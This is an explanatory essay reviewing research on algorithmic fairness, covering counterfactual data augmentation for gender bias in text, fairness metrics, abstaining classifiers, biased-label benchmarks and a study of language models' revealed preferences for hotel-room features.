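A widely used 2019 word list by Rowan Hall Maudslay and colleagues lacked both "herself" and "himself", so swapping words with it turned "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python" into a sentence about Anthony, who discovered "his passion" after "teaching herself". Word lists also ignore context. A woman called Memory, who had received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy, became someone who "received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

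Names are also hard to handle. Some earlier methods skipped every text containing a name, and others replaced names with a neutral symbol, even though a finished system has to read texts with names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired male and female first names using US government records, but no list is complete, and the name "Memory" was left unchanged.

A model that understands context could avoid such mistakes, but it needs pairs of original and correctly swapped texts to learn from. The 2023 paper manufactures them from the faulty output of the word list, using Wikipedia text:

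1. The word list swaps the gender words in each text.
2. ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that someone has replaced, flags those that look out of place, such as "Spinster", and the system blanks them out.
3. BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, fills the blanks.
4. A classifier discards texts whose gender has not changed.

A second BART model, the generator, then learns to turn each original into its repaired counterpart. During training, a separate gender classifier, the discriminator, checks whether the output has the opposite gender to the input. If it doesn't, the discriminator adds to the generator's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

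The discriminator can't easily work on finished words, because training adjusts a model through small, continuous changes and a word is either chosen or not. Tokpo and Calders therefore give the discriminator the generator's scores for every word in the vocabulary, before the generator picks one.

### How much fairer were the classifiers?

Tokpo and Calders trained BERT classifiers on the augmented data and measured the TPRD and the false positive rate difference (FPRD), the gap between the sexes in how often a classifier wrongly labels a negative case as positive. Lower values are better for both measures.

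| Training data | TPRD, biographies | FPRD, biographies | TPRD, comments | FPRD, comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| Word list, names unchanged | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Word list, names swapped | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.126 |
| Generator | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

On the biographies, the generator reduced TPRD from 0.105 to 0.043, while the word list with names reduced it to 0.045. Without error margins, a difference of 0.002 is no evidence that either is better. On the Jigsaw comments, the word list did better on both measures. Tokpo and Calders concluded that their generator mitigates bias better than word lists do, which seems too strong. The generator's text was somewhat more fluent than the word list's on the comments, with a perplexity of 92.8 against 109.5, but the two were almost equally fluent on the biographies.

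They had also chosen the training examples so that gender and label were more strongly associated than in the full datasets, to make the effects easier to detect. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it exaggerates how much bias anyone would remove in practice. The original TPRD of 0.940 on the comments is especially hard to believe. It would mean the classifier caught nearly all the toxic comments about one sex and almost none about the other. In their 2024 paper, which also used a deliberately skewed sample of these comments, the figure was 0.120.

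The generator sometimes changed more than gender. In one biography, Amy, with a Bachelor of Nursing, became Frank, with a *Master* of Nursing. In a comment, "Conservatives" became "libertarians". A few such changes may not matter, but the augmentation would add a bias of its own if the generated men regularly received better degrees than the women they were based on. Outside human evaluators could have checked for this, but the paper had none. Like the 2022 model, the generator treats gender as binary.

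### FairFlow: a dictionary from two words

Someone still had to compile the word list, a step that Tokpo and Calders (2024) tried to automate in *FairFlow*, starting from a single pair of words, "she" and "he". They collected BERT's embeddings of both words from many Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then used the classifier to find other words that resemble one or the other, such as "actress" and "uncle".

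FairFlow finds the counterpart of "actress" with an invertible network, a model whose calculations can also run backwards. The network converts the word's embedding into a list of numbers, the first few of which hold the information about gender. FairFlow replaces these with the average for male words and runs the network backwards, which should give an embedding close to that of "actor". It does this for every occurrence of the word and keeps the most frequent answer.

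Most of the resulting pairs are sensible, but the dictionary also pairs "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary". First names still came from Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list. FairFlow otherwise resembles the 2023 system, including the repair by ELECTRA and BART, but has no discriminator.

Tokpo and Calders tested one version with the old hand-made dictionary and one with the automatic dictionary.

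| Training data | TPRD, biographies | Accuracy, biographies | TPRD, comments | Accuracy, comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.133 | 91.2% | 0.120 | 88.5% |
| Word list | 0.055 | 92.5% | 0.010 | 90.3% |
| FairFlow, hand-made dictionary | 0.044 | 93.0% | 0.005 | 90.8% |
| FairFlow, automatic dictionary | 0.057 | 92.8% | 0.040 | 90.0% |

FairFlow beat the plain word list on both datasets when it used the hand-made dictionary, so repairing the sentences seems to help a little. With the automatic dictionary, it lost some of that gain, and on the comments it left a gap four times as large as the word list did. The automatic dictionary would mainly be useful for languages or attributes for which nobody has compiled a list. Tokpo and Calders showed a religious example, in which a convert to Roman Catholicism became a convert to Sunni Islam, but they measured the effects only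 for binary gender in English.

Accuracy rose along with fairness. The test sets contained equal numbers of men and women in each class, so a classifier that had learned to rely on gender was less accurate on them.

### Is a special generator still necessary?

Tokpo and Calders compared FairFlow with ChatGPT in 2024 by reading samples. In one, a biography of a winner of "Miss Ukraine-Earth" was rewritten to be about a man. The word-list method left the title unchanged and put him among the world's "most beautiful boys". ChatGPT and FairFlow both used "Mr" and "handsome", while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, changed the title to "Mister Ukraine-Hero". Tokpo and Calders found ChatGPT's versions good, but too expensive to produce in large numbers with few resources. ChatGPT also tended to leave some names unchanged, especially those of public figures. They thought better prompts could fix this,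 but that keeping famous names might be an advantage where facts matter.

Current models have probably made a generator like FairFlow unnecessary for writing the swapped text, except where someone has to process a huge collection very cheaply. Researchers now prompt a general model instead. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt to have the model change one characteristic and keep the rest, with the example that changing the gender of "a gay man" should give "a gay woman".

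Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) combine word lists with a language model in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. The model chooses the replacement from a list and checks the result. A human judge found 77% of its decisions about gender correct, compared with 40% for plain word swapping, but there was only one judge, who looked at 100 sentences. Leaving an unsuitable sentence unchanged also counted as correct. For religion, the assisted method was right only 46% of the time.

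Correcting the text doesn't necessarily make a model fairer, though. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the corrected text and got inconsistent results on bias tests. Some of the apparent improvement also occurred when they fine-tuned the models on the uncorrected text, a control that many earlier studies had left out. They had replaced male words with female ones but not the reverse, and their models came to associate stereotypically female jobs more strongly with women. Adding copies in both directions, as in the worked example, should reduce that risk.

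In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), Parihar, Parde and colleagues swapped words from a list and then had Llama-3-8B rephrase the sentences with more context. Ordinary counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) had lowered BERT's score on a test of basic language ability from 79.9 to 68.4, while the rephrased text kept it at 78.7. But the two methods reduced the gap between the sexes on Bias-in-Bios about equally. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), text written by a language model cut the gender gap in a classifier's accuracy from 7.2% to 1.9%. Simple pronoun swapping cut it to 0.7% but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Simple swaps may therefore remove much of the bias that any swap can remove, even though they produce bad English.

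Even a good writer cannot produce a sensible counterpart for some texts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests language models on emergency cases by changing the patient's gender, left out 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate complaints. A CV that mentions maternity leave is less clear-cut. One could change it to paternity leave, but employers may read the two differently, and someone has to decide whether the label should stay the same.

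## Did the Antwerp group stop working on tabular decisions?

No, the group's work on language models ran alongside a larger body of work on tabular data. Two of Calders's doctoral students completed theses in 2024. Ewoenam Tokpo's was about language systems, while Daphne Lenders's *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) was about automated decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, mostly based on tabular data. Calders supervised Lenders's thesis with Sylvie de Raedt, who contributed legal expertise. It is unclear whether Lenders has worked on language models since.

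### Why one number isn't enough

Lenders argues that nobody can judge a system's fairness by a single number, such as the discrimination score. Her example is a bank with a record of sexist lending and two models trained on its decisions.

| Applicant | Amount | Credit history | Bank | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman 1 | 10,000 | No defaults | Refused | Refused | Loan |
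| Woman 2 | 40,000 | Defaults | Refused | Loan | Loan |
| Man 1 | 30,000 | Unknown | Refused | Refused | Loan |
| Man 2 | 12,000 | No defaults | Loan | Loan | Loan |

Model A lends to one of the two women and one of the two men, so its discrimination score is zero. But it refuses to lend 10,000 to a woman who has never defaulted, although it lends 12,000 to a man with the same history. It also lends 40,000 to a woman who has defaulted. Lenders calls this cherry-picking, where a model reaches a target for a group by giving positive decisions to more or less arbitrary members of it. Checking only whether similar people get similar decisions isn't enough either, because a model can pass that check and still exclude most of a group.

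Model B lends to everyone, so its score is also zero. It matches the bank's decision in only one of four cases, while Model A matches it in three, so Model A would rank higher in the usual evaluation. But if all four applicants would have repaid, Model B is right about all of them and Model A about only two. Kamiran and Calders raised this problem in 2011, but they had no better labels to use.

Lenders advises using several measures and finding out where in the data a model discriminates, so that people can correct it there. She and Calders also reviewed six interactive tools for such audits. The tools were often weak at detecting discrimination against combinations of groups, such as black women, and at helping users understand its causes.

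### A classifier that can decline to decide

Some classifiers abstain when they are uncertain and leave the case to a person. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built one, called IFAC, that also abstains when a prediction looks discriminatory. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary classifier makes a prediction and estimates how likely it is to be right.
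2. IFAC checks whether the person belongs to a group at risk. Suppose the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of black people with a master's degree, but for only 40% of other people with one. This difference of 50 percentage points marks the group as at risk.
3. For people in such groups, IFAC uses situation testing, an existing method that compares a person with similar people. It finds the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside it. If the share with a good outcome is more than 30 points higher in the favoured group, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair.
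4. IFAC keeps predictions that are fair and confident. It passes a case to a person if the prediction is fair but uncertain, or unfair but confident. If the prediction is both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it, on the grounds that it was probably wrong anyway.

IFAC can also change decisions without anyone looking at them. In the main experiments, it could pass about 20% of cases to a person, and Lenders and colleagues set it to reverse predictions only if there were too many unfair ones to pass on.

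They tested IFAC on US census data by predicting whether people had a high income. One type of classifier, a random forest, was 78% accurate when it decided every case. Counting only the cases it decided, accuracy rose to 83% with abstention based only on uncertainty and to 80% with IFAC.

But abstaining only when uncertain made the classifier less fair. It reduced the share of high-earning white men wrongly predicted to have a low income, but increased that share in the other groups. The gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points, while the largest gap between any two groups with IFAC was 20. On data about criminal defendants, IFAC had a weaker effect on fairness, but it was as accurate as the method based on uncertainty.

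IFAC also shows the reviewer why it abstained. In two examples, it abstained from predicting a low income for a black woman in her thirties who worked in management. A reviewer might keep the low-income prediction for the first woman, because many of the white men IFAC compared her with had more education and worked longer hours. The men it compared the second woman with matched her on both, so a reviewer might override that prediction.

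The experiments had no human reviewers, so they don't show whether people would make fairer decisions with these explanations. The census task is also an awkward example, because the label records what people earn. If a reviewer changes the second woman's prediction to "high income", the new prediction may be wrong about her actual income even if she should earn that much. The method makes more sense for loans or hiring, where the output is a decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk decisions but, as Lenders and colleagues point out, says little about how it should work.

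### Two labels for every student

Testing whether a fairness method corrects unfair decisions requires knowing both the decisions people received and the ones they deserved. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents a dataset on secondary school students that includes both.

The fair label is whether a student passed an exam. Lenders and Calders considered it fair because every student had a chance to take the exam, whereas a rejected loan applicant never gets to show they would have repaid. Teachers also tend to mark exams by set criteria, and the pass rates were similar, about 84% for girls and 81% for boys.

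For the biased label, participants predicted the students' grades from descriptions of their background, free time and study habits, without seeing the exams. Lenders and Calders expected them to fall back on stereotypes of boys as lazy or immature. In a pilot study, participants rated the same eight profiles, but some saw them with the student's sex swapped. Some profiles got lower grades when they were presented as a boy's. In some cases the bias appeared only after participants read that boys do worse at school, so the main study gave some participants this information. The resulting labels were biased against boys.

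In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), Lenders and Calders trained fairness methods on the biased labels and tested them on the fair ones. Some methods that did well in the usual evaluation did less well at predicting who had really passed.

The biased labels are more realistic than ones a researcher changes at random, but they also contain errors unrelated to prejudice. The participants knew little about the students, less than a teacher or recruiter usually would, so many of their mistakes must have been bad guesses. A fairness method that is good at removing discrimination could therefore still do badly on this dataset because the labels are noisy. The exam results may not be entirely fair either. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used the dataset in a comparison of ten fairness methods and described the exam results as less biased rather than unbiased.

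### A fair world behind the data

Marco Favier, a colleague of Lenders's in Antwerp, and his co-authors developed the fair world framework, a theory of the same problem. They assume that a chosen fairness criterion holds in an underlying fair world, and that bias distorts this world into the data people observe. A fair model has to meet the criterion and make accurate predictions about the fair world.

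In the theory, a discrimination score of zero in the data doesn't guarantee a score of zero in the fair world if the data has selection bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could apply for a job, and 40 of each deserve it. If 40 of the unqualified women don't apply, 40 of the 60 female applicants deserve the job. Fair decisions would accept 67% of the female applicants and 40% of the male ones, so the score would be −27 points. To bring it to zero, an employer would have to reject deserving women or hire undeserving men.

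In *No evaluation without fair representation*, posted in March 2026, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested the theory on real data. They used the school records behind Lenders's dataset and records from two online courses. Male and female students had similar results, so the researchers treated the data as the fair world and added bias themselves. They treated boys and men, who did slightly worse, as the disadvantaged group.

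For label bias, they lowered the scores of that group and then applied the usual pass mark:

biased score = original score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise,

where β sets the strength of the bias. If grades run from 0 to 20 and β is 0.3, every boy loses 3 points. With a pass mark of 10, a boy with a 12 now fails, unless the noise saves him.

They created selection bias by removing people from the data in three ways:

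- Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group at random.
- Self-selection removes mainly its low scorers, as when less qualified women are more reluctant than similar men to apply for a job in a male-dominated field.
- Malicious selection removes successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the favoured group, which makes the gap between them look larger.

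Legast and colleagues trained models on the biased data, with and without fairness methods, and tested them on the original data. Label bias did a lot of damage. Selection bias often had little effect when there was plenty of data and the features predicted the result well. Random selection had almost no effect even when the features didn't predict the result well.

They gave these overall ratings to the two methods from Calders's early work and to deleting the sensitive attribute. The "fair baseline" is a model trained on the original data.

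| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighing | Helps | Close to the fair baseline | Close to the fair baseline |
| Massaging | Helps | Adds significant unfairness | Adds significant unfairness |
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | Helps | Close to the fair baseline | Close to the fair baseline |

Massaging changes labels, which can help when the labels are wrong. Under selection bias the labels are right, so massaging makes some of them wrong. With malicious selection, the gap between groups existed only because certain people were missing, and using massaging to close it led to models that favoured the disadvantaged group. With self-selection, the boys who remained already looked better than boys in general, and massaging changed still more of their labels to positive. Reweighing only changes how much each record counts, which roughly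 reverses the removal of people.

Deleting the sensitive attribute worked much better on the student data than in Kamiran and Calders's experiments, where it often barely reduced discrimination. The earlier finding still stands, because gender had little to do with the original results in the student data, and Legast and colleagues expect the method to do worse when other features are more closely correlated with the sensitive attribute.

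### Where the trade-off went

Several methods made the models both fairer and more accurate on the unbiased test data. The early papers had found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so correcting an unfair decision counted as an error.

The choice of test data can reverse the ranking of methods. Legast and colleagues took data from an online course where 82% of the students were men, added label bias, and evaluated the models on both the original, fair version and the biased one. One method changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until both groups have equal rates of positive decisions. It was one of the two best on the fair version but looked poor in both accuracy and fairness on the biased version. Massaging and deleting the sensitive attribute looked good on the biased version but lost a lot of accuracy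 on the fair version.

The trade-off disappears partly because the researchers chose data in which men and women had nearly equal results, so a perfectly accurate model has a discrimination score close to zero. If the correct labels differ between the groups, as in the mortgage case from the early papers, forcing the score to zero still reduces accuracy.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a loss of accuracy on biased records is a poor measure of whether a fairness method has failed. But banks and employers still have no fair labels to test against.

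### The balance in 2025 and 2026

The rest of the field also moved away from classification only gradually. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024), which is also part of Lenders's thesis, reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law. The share about classification fell from about 64% in 2018 to 46% in 2023, but classification was still the most common topic. Only 13 papers were about generative AI. Other work on language had its own category, so a paper on classifying hate speech counted as language processing. Lenders and Oloo warn that their general search terms may have favoured classification, and their figures end before most of the research on current language models.

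Calders's recent publications still lean towards classification. The University of Antwerp's list of his work has five entries from 2025 and 2026. Three are about fairness: the assumptions behind it, how fair classification changes the ranking of people within a group, and how label and selection bias affect fairness methods. The other two are a paper on language models and an article in the newspaper *De Standaard* about studying in times of AI. The list omits his paper with Legast and Fouss, which is also about tabular decisions.

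The paper on language models, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), is about preferences rather than discrimination. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues asked what preferences a model reveals when it makes a choice for a user and there is no right answer. They gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, which differed in price and in features such as the view and the cancellation terms. To these choices they fitted a standard economic model, which estimates how much each feature and the price affect the decision. Comparing a feature's effect with that of price gives the willingness to pay for it, the extra price at which the feature stops being worth it. These are the results in Hong Kong dollars, next to those of an earlier study of people.

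| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The models assigned less value to the view than people did, and more to club access and free cancellation. This was partly due to the wording. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the club, the models' willingness to pay for it fell by about half, so a hotel might be able to influence a model by describing a feature at greater length.

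Information about the user had an even larger effect. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, so its estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to 92,562 dollars, although no room cost more than 3,200. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room.

Reusens and colleagues did examine one kind of bias, a preference for whichever option comes first. Some smaller models chose the first room regardless of its features, and order also had some effect on the larger ones. But the researchers didn't compare men with women or one ethnic group with another. The choice of a cheap room for the student isn't evidence of a stereotype either, because the prompt said that the student wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. The same method could be used to test whether a model spends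 a user's money differently depending on the user's gender.
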